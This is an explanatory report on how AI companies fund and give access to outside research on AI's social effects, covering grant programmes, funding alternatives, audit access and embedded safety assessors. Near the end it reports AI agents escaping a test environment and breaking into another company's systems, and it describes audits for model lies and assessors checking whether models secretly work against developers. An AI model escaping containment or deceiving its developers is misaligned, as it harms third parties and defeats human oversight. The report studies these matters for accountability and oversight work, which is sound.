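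Disclosure also can't make up for studies that were never done, and readers can't tell from it how far to discount the ones that exist. Someone who ignored every social media article with an industry tie would lose half of the leading research, much of it probably correct. Abdalla and Abdalla favour going further and ending or severely limiting financial relationships between companies and researchers. That would remove more of the bias, but some research wouldn't get done without replacement funding.

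Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they begin, makes it harder to bury a disappointing result. It offers less protection when the company controls the product under study. The academics who worked with Meta on the 2020 election had preregistered their plans, but during the study Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, perhaps simply to protect the election. One paper didn't mention the measures, so its reviewers and editors couldn't take them into account. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* criticises Meta's control over the data and the academics' reliance on its classification of content. The researchers acknowledge that the disputed study's results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but they maintain that the findings hold, Startup Daily reports. Outsiders can't settle the matter by rerunning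 the study, because only Meta can recreate the conditions.

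## What outside research do AI companies pay for, and are there better ways to pay?

Since December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised about $214 million for outside research on AI's social effects and on how society should respond. Almost all of it comes from one Anthropic fund. A company can bias a field by choosing which honest researchers to pay, so it matters who picks the projects, whether the researchers can publish what they find, and what data they get.

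### The main programmes

Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI and the economy in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published the following month, lays out what the company wanted to fund. Anthropic is also offering $5 million to people who design tests of how chatbots affect users' wellbeing.

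OpenAI has several smaller programmes. It offered up to $2 million for work on mental health in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), and $5 million for studies of 13- to 17-year-olds in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). In November 2026 it pledged another $2 million to an international research network on children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange also pays outside economists to work with the company's usage data (OpenAI, 2026).

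| Programme | Total | Each grant | Who chooses | Publication | Data or tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, economic fund | $200 million | Mostly $5–30 million | Not stated | Wants findings shared publicly at milestones | Not stated |
| Anthropic, wellbeing tests | $5 million | Not stated | Not stated | Required | Use of its models, technical help |
| OpenAI, mental health | Up to $2 million | $5,000–100,000 | Internal researchers and experts | Not stated | Not stated |
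| OpenAI, teenagers | $5 million | Up to $1 million | Internal experts and advisors | Encouraged but optional | Not stated |
| OpenAI, children's network | $2 million | Not stated | Not stated | Promised, even for negative results | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Economic Research Exchange | Not stated | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month | OpenAI | Through OpenAI's review | Usage data, but no conversations |

"Not stated" means that the company left the point out of its announcement. It may tell applicants more.

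Anthropic has promised more than 20 times as much as OpenAI, but most of its money is for studying policies such as retraining and income support. For programmes on how chatbots affect their users, OpenAI has promised $9 million and Anthropic $5 million.

Other large technology companies have run their own programmes. Google's charitable arm set up the $20 million Digital Futures Project in 2023 to support think tanks and universities working on AI policy. Microsoft's Accelerate Foundation Models Research programme has mostly given academics free use of models. In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, gave $50,000 each to six scientists studying safety and wellbeing on Instagram.

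Facebook also paid for an early academic centre in this field. In January 2019 it promised the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years to create an Institute for Ethics in AI, which both said would be independent. German newspapers later reported that the contract let Facebook stop its yearly payments and required the university to get its consent before replacing the institute's director. The institute's staff were free to publish whatever they liked, but on those terms they would have known each year that their budget depended on the company's goodwill. The terms don't show that Facebook influenced any of the research.

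### What OpenAI's terms allow

OpenAI's call for research on teenagers is the most detailed of these announcements. One criterion is independence, meaning people should be able to trust a study's results whether they help or hurt AI companies. Applicants must declare any industry funding, and OpenAI may give preference to studies of ChatGPT itself. That preference is welcome, because a company trying to avoid scrutiny would rather fund general research on teenagers and technology.

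But the reviewers are OpenAI's own experts and advisors, and another criterion is how well a study complements the company's internal research agenda. Suppose a psychologist proposes to test whether ChatGPT's memory feature makes teenagers lonelier, and OpenAI has decided not to study that. A reviewer could score her proposal high for filling a gap or low for fitting the agenda poorly. She can't tell which is more likely because she can't see the agenda.

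OpenAI requires a final report from every team and strongly encourages teams to publish, but doesn't make publication a condition of the grant. Disappointing results may therefore be published less often than pleasing ones, even if OpenAI never objects to a paper. One team might find that a new safeguard helps teenagers and publish at once, while another finds that it does nothing, sends OpenAI its report and moves on. Parents would then hear only about the success. OpenAI could require publication at almost no expense.

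Teams also have to send an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. This could help OpenAI fix a dangerous feature quickly, but it also lets the company prepare its response before anyone else knows the results. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 13 November 2026, so they have at most four and a half months before the update is due. In that time they may need to get ethical approval and parents' consent, and recruit the teenagers. OpenAI doesn't rule out longer studies, but this timetable suits a survey much better than a study that follows teenagers for a year or more.

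The Economic Research Exchange gives researchers something they can't get elsewhere, which is OpenAI's own usage data. They sign a confidentiality agreement, do the analysis themselves and never see conversations. A project that ran for a full year would receive

$25,000 + 12 × $7,500 = $115,000.

OpenAI says that researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with its economists and coordinate publication through an agreed review of accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Checking for private information is reasonable, but "appropriate context" is vague enough that a company could use it to ask for a more favourable introduction or to delay a paper until it has a policy to announce. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if a researcher disagrees. Setting a deadline after which researchers could publish anyway, provided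 they left out private data, would remove most of the problem.

OpenAI made its clearest promises about independence to the children's network, saying that the research teams would control their own conclusions and that the findings would come out even if they were negative or inconclusive. But EconoTimes notes that OpenAI didn't name the teams, give a timetable or explain how the money would be divided, so outsiders can't yet check whether OpenAI is keeping these promises.

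### Anthropic's tests of wellbeing

Anthropic says its wellbeing grantees will work "fully independently", and they must publish their tests for any developer to use. It wants tests made up of long conversations, because someone in distress may not mention self-harm at first. It also wants designers to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and to compare their automated scoring with experts' judgement.

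These are good requirements, and other developers could use the tests too. But the tests will measure what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the reader. Anthropic's Safeguards team has also published guidance on what makes a wellbeing test rigorous. Even if the guidance is sound, a company that recommends a method and pays people to use it can make that method standard before anyone has compared it with the alternatives.

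### Seven to forty large projects

Anthropic expects most grants from its economic fund to be between $5 million and $30 million. If it spent the whole fund on grants of one size, it could pay for

$200 million ÷ $30 million ≈ 7 projects, or $200 million ÷ $5 million = 40 projects.

Anthropic used to give much smaller grants. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, reported that the company started its Economic Futures Program in June 2025, soon after chief executive Dario Amodei predicted severe job losses. Anthropic initially offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000 and asked them to share their findings within six months. It says it switched to large grants because it struggled to manage many small ones and thinks large projects will have more effect.

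Large grants let economists run valuable studies that $50,000 could not pay for, such as giving people a guaranteed income for several years to see what they do with it, or quickly expanding a retraining scheme across a whole state to find out whether it still works. But a single $30 million project would take 15% of the fund, so each choice matters a great deal. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million or accept proposals from individuals, and it expects non-profits to have experience running large field experiments. Established institutions will find these rules easiest to meet.

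The fund has five priorities: how employers introduce AI, how workers move to new jobs, income support, ways to give workers a share of AI's profits, and public investment. Most of this research concerns what governments should do once AI has disrupted the economy. The fund is partly meant to test measures that Anthropic proposed in its own June 2026 policy framework. This research could help governments but reveal little about Anthropic's products. For example, a trial might show that a course helps unemployed clerks find work, but not whether they lost their jobs because of Claude.

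The first priority is the most closely related to the products' own effects. Anthropic is willing to fund experiments that introduce AI in randomly chosen firms or teams, including comparisons between systems that workers helped design and systems that managers imposed. Researchers could use these experiments to find out who gains and who loses from AI at work.

Some of the agenda also goes against Anthropic's financial interest, which suggests that the company doesn't want only flattering research. Anthropic invites economists to study taxes on computing power and automation, and ABC News reports that Amodei has suggested taxing "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income.

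Anthropic's published agenda doesn't name the people who make the decisions, and the company could easily be more open about who they are. Equitable Growth's *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation* (2024) called for research on similar subjects and named the five members of its advisory committee, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman. Those advisers have their own views, but applicants could look up those views.

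### The charge of "grantwashing"

In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025), J. Nathan Matias and Avriel Epps, academics who study technology's effects on people, accuse OpenAI of using its mental health grants to look responsible. By "grantwashing" they mean giving a small sum to research that is bound to fail because the company is withholding the money and information the research needs. They point out that OpenAI announced the grants a week after its lawyers argued that the company wasn't to blame for a California teenager's suicide.

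They compare OpenAI's grants, which ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, with those of the National Institute of Mental Health, the main US government funder in the field. The institute's median research project grant in 2024 was $642,918, more than six times OpenAI's largest. OpenAI's $2 million total would have paid for about three grants of the institute's median size. The real gap is probably wider, because American health agencies usually report what a project receives in one year, and many projects run for several years.

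The comparison is partly unfair, because OpenAI invited datasets, scoring guides and studies of the slang people use when they talk about mental health, as well as clinical research. A linguist could do useful work on slang for $50,000, but a grant of that size couldn't pay for a study of whether ChatGPT prevents or causes suicide attempts. Even a trial limited to users whom OpenAI's software had flagged would need about 13,000 people, so a $100,000 grant would provide less than $8 per person.

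Matias and Epps also argue that underfunded studies do harm by creating doubt. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot feature harms users, and ten small studies each have a 20% chance of detecting the harm. On average, eight will find nothing, and the company can truthfully tell a court that most research shows no clear harm. Researchers could reduce this risk by using the same measures and pooling their data, and OpenAI could have made this a condition of the grants.

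Money alone would not resolve their complaint about access to data. They write that OpenAI has reportedly developed ways to identify users who may be in distress, but offered the grant winners no access to records of how people use its products. A psychologist without those records has to recruit suicidal people herself and rely on what they remember of their chats.

They also report from their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company for a death refuse to talk to scientists who take that company's money. If only company-funded scientists can afford to do such research, it will leave out some of the people with the most to say about what went wrong.

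Matias and Epps go too far when they say that the "grantwashing playbook works every time". They give one earlier example, Meta's 2019 grants, and don't show that those grants misled the public or delayed a law. Matias also co-founded the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for other sources of funding. But their argument doesn't depend on OpenAI having bad motives, because a grant too small to answer its question fails whatever the funder intended.

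In January 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1,000 applications for its grants and said it was looking for ways to expand the work. If the average grant was $50,000, it could fund 40 applications, or about one in 25. The high demand suggests that researchers have few other places to apply. It also gives the company's panel a great deal of influence, because the panel can choose among so many proposals.

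OpenAI's programme for teenagers, announced nine months after Matias and Epps published their essay, addresses some of these criticisms. Its largest grant is ten times as big, and reviewers consider a study's independence. But OpenAI's staff still choose the projects, and the call for proposals includes no offer of usage data.

### Larger grants and the questions they leave out

Anthropic's fund is large, and *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026) asks what harm the money will do to the "funding-starved social sciences" that accept it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, argued with James Weatherall in *The Misinformation Age* that an industry can mislead people by paying for accurate research, for instance on other causes of a problem it contributes to. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* applies this argument to philosophers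 with ties to AI companies. Even readers who can judge such a philosopher's arguments can't see which questions he chose not to address.

If many of the best labour economists spend the next five years on retraining and income support, fewer will study whether employers should be adopting AI so quickly, or whether Anthropic's sales methods encourage employers to cut junior jobs. This would be true even if every project Anthropic funded were excellent.

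In philosophy, readers may not learn who paid for the research. O'Connor and Callender, in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, write that rules about declaring conflicts of interest are "basically non-existent" in the field. They want journals to introduce disclosure as an easy first step, though this wouldn't make up for the questions that nobody studied.

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2026) makes a similar case about social science as a whole in *How should social science think about AI?*, which summarises a *New York Times* article he wrote with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. They observe that the Trump administration has cut federal money for the social sciences just as OpenAI and Anthropic are offering large sums, and that many social scientists have left universities for AI companies. They think the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition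 than questioning it". Farrell accepts that some people at these companies care about the public interest, but he suspects senior managers also want to make an unpopular technology easier to accept.

Anthropic's list of priorities supports the point about smoothing the transition. Almost every project on the list is about how people can cope with or benefit from rapid adoption of AI, which Anthropic takes for granted. Farrell offers no direct evidence of the managers' motives.

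Anthropic justified its economic programme by saying that no single organisation, including an AI company, can answer these questions alone. That is true, and it is a good reason to pay outside researchers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should choose them. A better defence is that some of these trials might not happen if researchers turned down Anthropic's money. For example, an economist who wants to test wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI may have no government agency to apply to.

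So researchers who accept this money aren't necessarily acting badly, and their findings may be important. The criticism applies to the field's balance of funding, which one researcher can do little to change. To correct it, other funders would have to pay for research on the neglected questions, or the companies would have to let someone else choose what their money supports.

### Five other ways to pay

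Other fields have tried several ways of funding outside research, and critics of AI companies have proposed more. These methods differ in who pays, who chooses the research and who can withdraw the money.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses | Who can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project's share for ethics | Taxpayers | The agencies running the project | Those agencies or Congress |
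| Health Effects Institute | Carmakers and a US government agency | Independent scientists | Any carmaker, or the agency |
| Britain's gambling levy | Gambling companies, by law | For research, a public funding body | The government, but no company |
| AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | AI companies and charities | An independent non-profit | Any contributor |
| A third of AI research budgets (proposed) | AI companies and public funders | Each company or funder | Each company or funder |

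Leaders of the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 to map all human genes, reserved 3–5% of its annual research budget for studying ethical, legal and social questions. Matias and Epps want AI companies to spend the same share on independent safety research, an idea they credit to the sociologist Alondra Nelson. With a fixed percentage, funding grows as the technology does, and a company can't treat a sum like $2 million as generous.

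Reserving a percentage of a budget for outside research doesn't make the research independent. In the genome project, the agencies that paid for the science also ran the ethics programme. Matias and Epps say the programme kept up with new risks, at least when researchers were free to challenge the genetics establishment, so reserving a percentage wasn't enough even there. An AI company could reserve 5% of its budget and spend all of that money on questions that suit the company.

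The Health Effects Institute was set up in the United States in 1980 to study the health effects of air pollution from vehicles. The car industry and its regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency, have traditionally each paid half of the core budget. A committee of scientists, not the funders, chooses the studies. A second committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them regardless of whom they favour.

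The institute's most famous project shows why this can be worth the trouble. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that people in American cities with dirtier air died sooner. Industry groups demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. They eventually gave the institute access, and a new team reanalysed all the data and confirmed the main findings in 2000. Harvard did not have to give participants' records to the industry, and the industry could hardly dismiss a check by an institute it helped fund.

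An AI version could do the same with private conversations. Suppose OpenAI published a study finding that ChatGPT doesn't make teenagers lonelier, and critics didn't believe it. A jointly funded institute could examine the records and report whether the result held, without releasing any chats.

The arrangement worked partly because both sides needed it. The agency was setting pollution limits that would cost carmakers a lot of money, so the carmakers wanted evidence the agency would accept. AI companies have less reason to pay if no regulator is about to set limits on, say, emotional dependence. Either side can also stop contributing.

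**Britain's gambling levy.** For years, gambling companies in Great Britain had to give money for research, prevention and treatment, but each decided how much, and some gave token sums. In April 2025 the government replaced this with a compulsory levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what a company keeps after paying out winnings. Most online casinos and bookmakers pay the top rate. A fifth of the money goes to research, through the public funding body UK Research and Innovation, and the rest pays for treatment and prevention.

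A gambling company therefore can't punish researchers by withdrawing its money, and companies that pay don't lose out to rivals that refuse. Researchers may also find it easier to recruit people who have been harmed, because no company is the named sponsor. But ministers can change the levy's rates or redirect the money, and a public funder may be cautious about research that embarrasses the government. Collecting a levy is also simpler in gambling than it would be in AI, because gambling companies need a licence and the regulator knows who they are.

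In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay into a shared **AI Assessment Fund**. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or by their estimate $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the people who assess the models.

Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, the American energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from it in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud. A pooled fund removes assessors' fear that a harsh report will lose them the next contract. They also address subtler conflicts of interest, such as an assessor who owns shares in the company or hopes to work there. They would make assessors move on from a company after a fixed period and give them a protected way to report interference.

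The fund is meant for assessments of dangerous models, but a similar one could support research on loneliness or jobs. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, make the first contribution. The fund's weakness is that contributions are voluntary, so its largest contributor could leave if a report criticized it. A contract that committed each company for five years would help.

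**A third of research budgets.** In October 2023, a group of researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI, asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. This is by far the largest of the five proposals, but it wouldn't guarantee any money for outside research on social effects. A company could spend the whole third on its own engineers. They might study how to stop models from deceiving users, which is important but wouldn't show whether teenagers have become lonelier.

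### What two of these would cost Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic published detailed accounts because it planned to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). Over the same period it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss*, 2026).

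To apply the genome project's share, we need Anthropic's research budget. The computing figure also covers the cost of answering customers' requests and leaves out researchers' salaries, so we assume that half of it, about $4.47 billion, was for research.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Genome project's share | 3–5% of $4.47 billion | $134–224 million |
| Britain's top levy rate | 1.1% of $16.3 billion | $179 million |
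| Part of that levy for research | A fifth of $179 million | $36 million |

The genome project's share would start at $67 million if research took a quarter of the computing budget, and could reach $335 million if it took three-quarters. The levy is easier to calculate because it depends only on revenue, which auditors already check. A company could reduce a charge on its "research budget" by relabelling some spending.

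Under the central assumption, matching the genome project's share would cost Anthropic roughly as much every six months as it has promised for its entire economic fund. That cost would also be rising. Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion for the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

Anthropic could probably afford either arrangement, but the full levy would have increased its $693 million operating loss in the first half of 2026 by about a quarter. The research part alone would have increased it by 5%. The proposal from Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues would have required about $1.5 billion over the same six months, although Anthropic's existing safety research would count towards it. The AI Assessment Fund's 0.05% would come to only about $4.5 million if applied to Anthropic's computing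 costs.

The research part of the levy may be the most realistic target. It would raise $36 million from one company in half a year, enough to pay for about 56 median-sized grants from the National Institute of Mental Health. That is four times as much research as OpenAI's three programmes on mental health, teenagers and children fund combined. Universities might struggle to spend the larger sums well at first, because they would need to train more people who understand both AI and long-term studies of health or employment.

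### What a company could do now

A levy needs a law, but a company could give researchers much of the same independence by giving up control of money it has already promised. Anthropic could transfer the $200 million to an outside foundation in one payment, with no right to take it back. A board of economists, trade unionists and people who have lost work to AI could choose the projects, and Anthropic's staff could comment on proposals without voting. Anthropic would still have limited the money to economic research, but it would not decide which questions the researchers asked or whose methods they used.

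OpenAI could do the same for teenagers with $5 million, and require every team to register its plan and publish its results. It would also need to let the chosen researchers study its usage data on equal terms, whether or not they criticised the company. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a small step in that direction. Three outside groups designed their own studies of aggregate usage data, and Anthropic collected the data for them. Without such an arrangement, a foundation with $200 million could pay for many surveys of teenagers, but the company would still decide whether anyone could compare the teenagers' answers with what the chatbot had told them.

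## What access do outside researchers need, and what do they get?

Outside researchers who study AI's social effects mostly need a company's usage data or the chance to run experiments with its users, but companies mostly offer them ways to use or test the model. Even with a free subscription and the model's weights, a psychologist couldn't tell whether teenagers who talk to the model every night have stopped seeing their friends.

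### Six kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the researcher receives | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Replies to the researcher's own messages | Does the chatbot suggest different careers to girls and boys? |
| Probabilities | How likely the model rated each possible next word | How close did it come to giving a harmful reply? |
| Inner workings | The weights, and the numbers the model calculates while it answers | Why does it suggest different careers? |
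| Documents and staff | Test results, records of decisions, interviews | Which safeguards did managers reject? |
| Usage data | Totals or conversations from real users | How many teenagers talk to the chatbot after midnight? |
| Experiments on live users | The power to change the product for some users | Does the memory feature make teenagers lonelier? |

Anyone with an account can study a chatbot's outputs, which researchers call black-box access. That is enough for the question about careers, because a researcher can send the same message thousands of times and change only the name. But she needs the product to stay the same during the test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies may change or withdraw a model that researchers are studying. An outsider also can't easily tell whether a refusal came from the model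 or from a separate filter.

Outputs, probabilities and inner workings tell researchers about the model, but most social effects happen to people. Usage data are more relevant, depending on how much the company shares. Totals can show how many teenagers chat after midnight. A researcher who can follow the same anonymous account for a year can also see whether a teenager who began by asking for homework help later confided in the model. She would still have to ask the teenagers whether they were lonely, so the most useful records are ones she can match, with consent, to a questionnaire. The three outside groups that studied Claude with Anthropic's help received only aggregate data.

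Even detailed records show patterns of use but not what caused them. To learn whether the memory feature makes teenagers lonelier, researchers need an experiment on live users, which only the company can run.

Companies have a large advantage in this research because they hold the usage records. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study that the company called the largest so far. University economists helped with the study, but they could not have done it without OpenAI's records.

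Even those records contain little evidence of some effects, such as lost jobs. An economist studying job losses could use them only to work out which employers had adopted AI, and when.

### What an auditor gains from seeing inside a model

People who argue about access often assume that an auditor who sees more of a model will do a better job. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by simulating three kinds of audit. In each, they varied three things:

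- **Access.** The auditor saw only the model's answer, or also its probabilities, or also some of its hidden layers, which are the calculations between the question and the answer.
- **Data.** The auditor could put more or fewer questions to the model, or study more or fewer of its replies.
- **Compute.** The auditor had a smaller or larger program for analysing the results.

The "auditor" was a small neural network. The researchers trained it on examples with known answers, then tested it on new ones. They ran each combination of access, data and compute 64 times to separate its effect from luck.

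The first audit tested fairness by estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models that gave yes-or-no answers and deliberately made some less fair than others. Asking more questions cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor's program was reasonably large. Making the program larger cut it by 2 to 10 points, while deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3.

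The reason is that unfairness of this kind is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain the information. The auditor mainly needs enough of them. Suppose an auditor puts *n* questions to a model, half about each group, and about half the answers are yes. If she simply compares the two averages, her typical error is

√(0.25 ÷ (n/2) + 0.25 ÷ (n/2)) = 1 ÷ √n.

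With 100 questions she would typically be wrong by about 10 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about one.

**Manipulation.** The second audit looked for a dishonest developer, such as a company that is asked how its hiring program rates one applicant and sends back the program's answer about someone else. In the simulation, the developer chose a similar case that received the opposite answer with about the same confidence, which made the switch hard to spot.

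An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of the number of questions. The measure was how often the auditor would find a random switched answer more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gets 50%. On average across the different amounts of data and compute, seeing the model's raw score added 8 points, and seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 6. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 5, bringing the average to about 69%.

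Access to a model's internal calculations matters because a whole chain of calculations that fits the question is much harder to fake than a yes. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries details of the question that later layers have lost. Asking more questions also helped, but only up to about 100 per model.

In the third audit, the auditor had to judge whether replies from four published language models, including one with 72 billion parameters, were lies. It scored 90% with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, and 92% with only 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer it scored 98%, and further layers added little.

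These scores fell sharply when the models lied in ways that were not in the auditor's training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 99% to 67%, and the auditor performed close to chance on one kind of lie. Extra access sometimes made the auditor worse, perhaps because it had learned the details of one kind of lie too well. Outside researchers with full access may therefore still miss unfamiliar problems.

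The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs, so their exact figures won't carry over to a chatbot. Some of the published charts also show the best of the 64 runs, which overstates how well the auditor does. But the reasoning behind the main results is simple enough to be useful. A researcher who suspects that a chatbot gives girls different careers advice should ask for thousands of free queries before she asks for the weights. If she suspects that the company is showing her a better-behaved version than the public gets, free queries won't help much.

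Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could bargain over access. A company that wants to keep its model's workings secret could instead offer more queries and computing power, if these would help the audit. This bargain doesn't extend to social effects, because researchers can't learn how many of a model's users are lonely by querying the model.

### Permission to test a released product

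A researcher can test a public chatbot without special access, but she may not have permission. To find out how it answers a suicidal teenager, she has to pretend to be one, perhaps in thousands of conversations. The company's monitoring software may flag this as misuse and close her account.

When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their products. One co-author, the film artist Reid Southen, had lost his account with the image generator Midjourney after showing that it could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Many illustrators would want to know this, and he needed no confidential information to discover it.

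One proposal is a two-part safe harbour, in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who study their products in good faith under stated rules.

- A legal safe harbour would stop the company from suing researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- A technical safe harbour would stop it from suspending their accounts. A university or non-profit could vouch for researchers in advance, or the company could explain each suspension and hear appeals.

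The second protection is at least as important as the first, because a suspension can end a project without any lawsuit. A psychologist who uses one account for all her work may decide not to risk losing it over a single study.

Longpre and colleagues say that researchers respond to this uncertainty by choosing less controversial subjects and copying what others have done safely. They also describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who had an interest in better access, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

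Adoption of safe harbours has been limited. Large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise legal protection to people who report security flaws under their rules. These promises don't easily cover a study of whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders. In January 2026, nearly two years after the proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) still listed safe harbours among the steps that developers and policymakers needed to take. It called for protections that depend on researchers following good practice, without leaving harms for which nobody was liable.

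A safe harbour is the easiest help for a company to give, since the company doesn't have to disclose anything or produce new data. It is also open to people the company would never invite. Most existing company programmes instead require an application or a contract.

### Free subscriptions for academics

R&D World reports that OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives qualifying projects credits to use its models. Credits suit fairness audits that need thousands of questions, because researchers can use their own software to send the questions automatically.

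OpenAI's much larger programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, has a different purpose. It launched in July 2026 for scientists, mathematicians and engineers. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) lists biology, chemistry, computer science, engineering, mathematics and physics among the fields covered, and says each participant's free access was roughly equal to a $200-a-month subscription. More than 13,000 people applied in the first wave, for themselves and up to four colleagues each. OpenAI said in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that it would fill the first 10,000 places by lottery.

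In November OpenAI expanded the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers. *Broadening access to AI for scientists* offers 50,000 new grants to eligible applicants in the order they apply. Each grant gives the recipient and up to two collaborators ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription than the one in the July programme.

This is generous, and selecting researchers by lottery or queue prevents the company from favouring those who praise it. But the programme supports research *with* AI far more than research *on* it. A chemist can use ChatGPT to plan an experiment. A psychologist studying ChatGPT can send it test messages, but a subscription doesn't let her see the model's inner workings or other people's conversations, or change the product for a group of users.

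On the day it announced the expansion, OpenAI published *Science at the Frontier*, its own report on how more than 1,800 scientists used ChatGPT. It found that 68% had used the chatbot to develop research ideas, and that 98% of the scientists it surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Scientists got free use of ChatGPT, but a free subscription doesn't include the usage data that a sociologist of science would need to check these findings.

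### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access comparable to that of some company employees. Current embedded assessors study dangerous behaviour by AI models rather than loneliness or jobs. Their terms still matter for research on social effects, because they have the deepest access that AI companies have granted to outsiders, and a social scientist working inside a company would probably face similar terms.

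OpenAI has let outsiders test unreleased models since GPT-4, under tighter terms than it uses now. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes extracts from its contracts with testers. Testers could publish their work only if they first submitted it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". The contracts also treated anything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it named several critical-minded organisations that had published. But a right of approval lets a company block a paper for any reason. Publishing the terms was still useful because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, the public rarely sees them.

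Outsiders could do little to investigate a serious incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation involved three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

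Three people working for six days provide only 18 person-days of work. Having to agree on the questions in advance limits investigators even more, because they often don't know what to ask until they have seen the evidence.

In September the heads of AI companies promised to give outsiders employee-like access to how they train, test and deploy their models, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deception, welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months. OpenAI also published its own principles for assessors in September, which included time to fix problems before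 publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from the non-profit METR had employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

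OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate agreement.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
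| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Six people for four months is a far larger effort than the Hugging Face inquiry. But critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that these terms fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow remits and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has no prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing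 anything substantive.

Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI was quietly retreating from it. OpenAI had recently fired him, so he may have a grievance, but he knew better than most people what outside investigators lacked.

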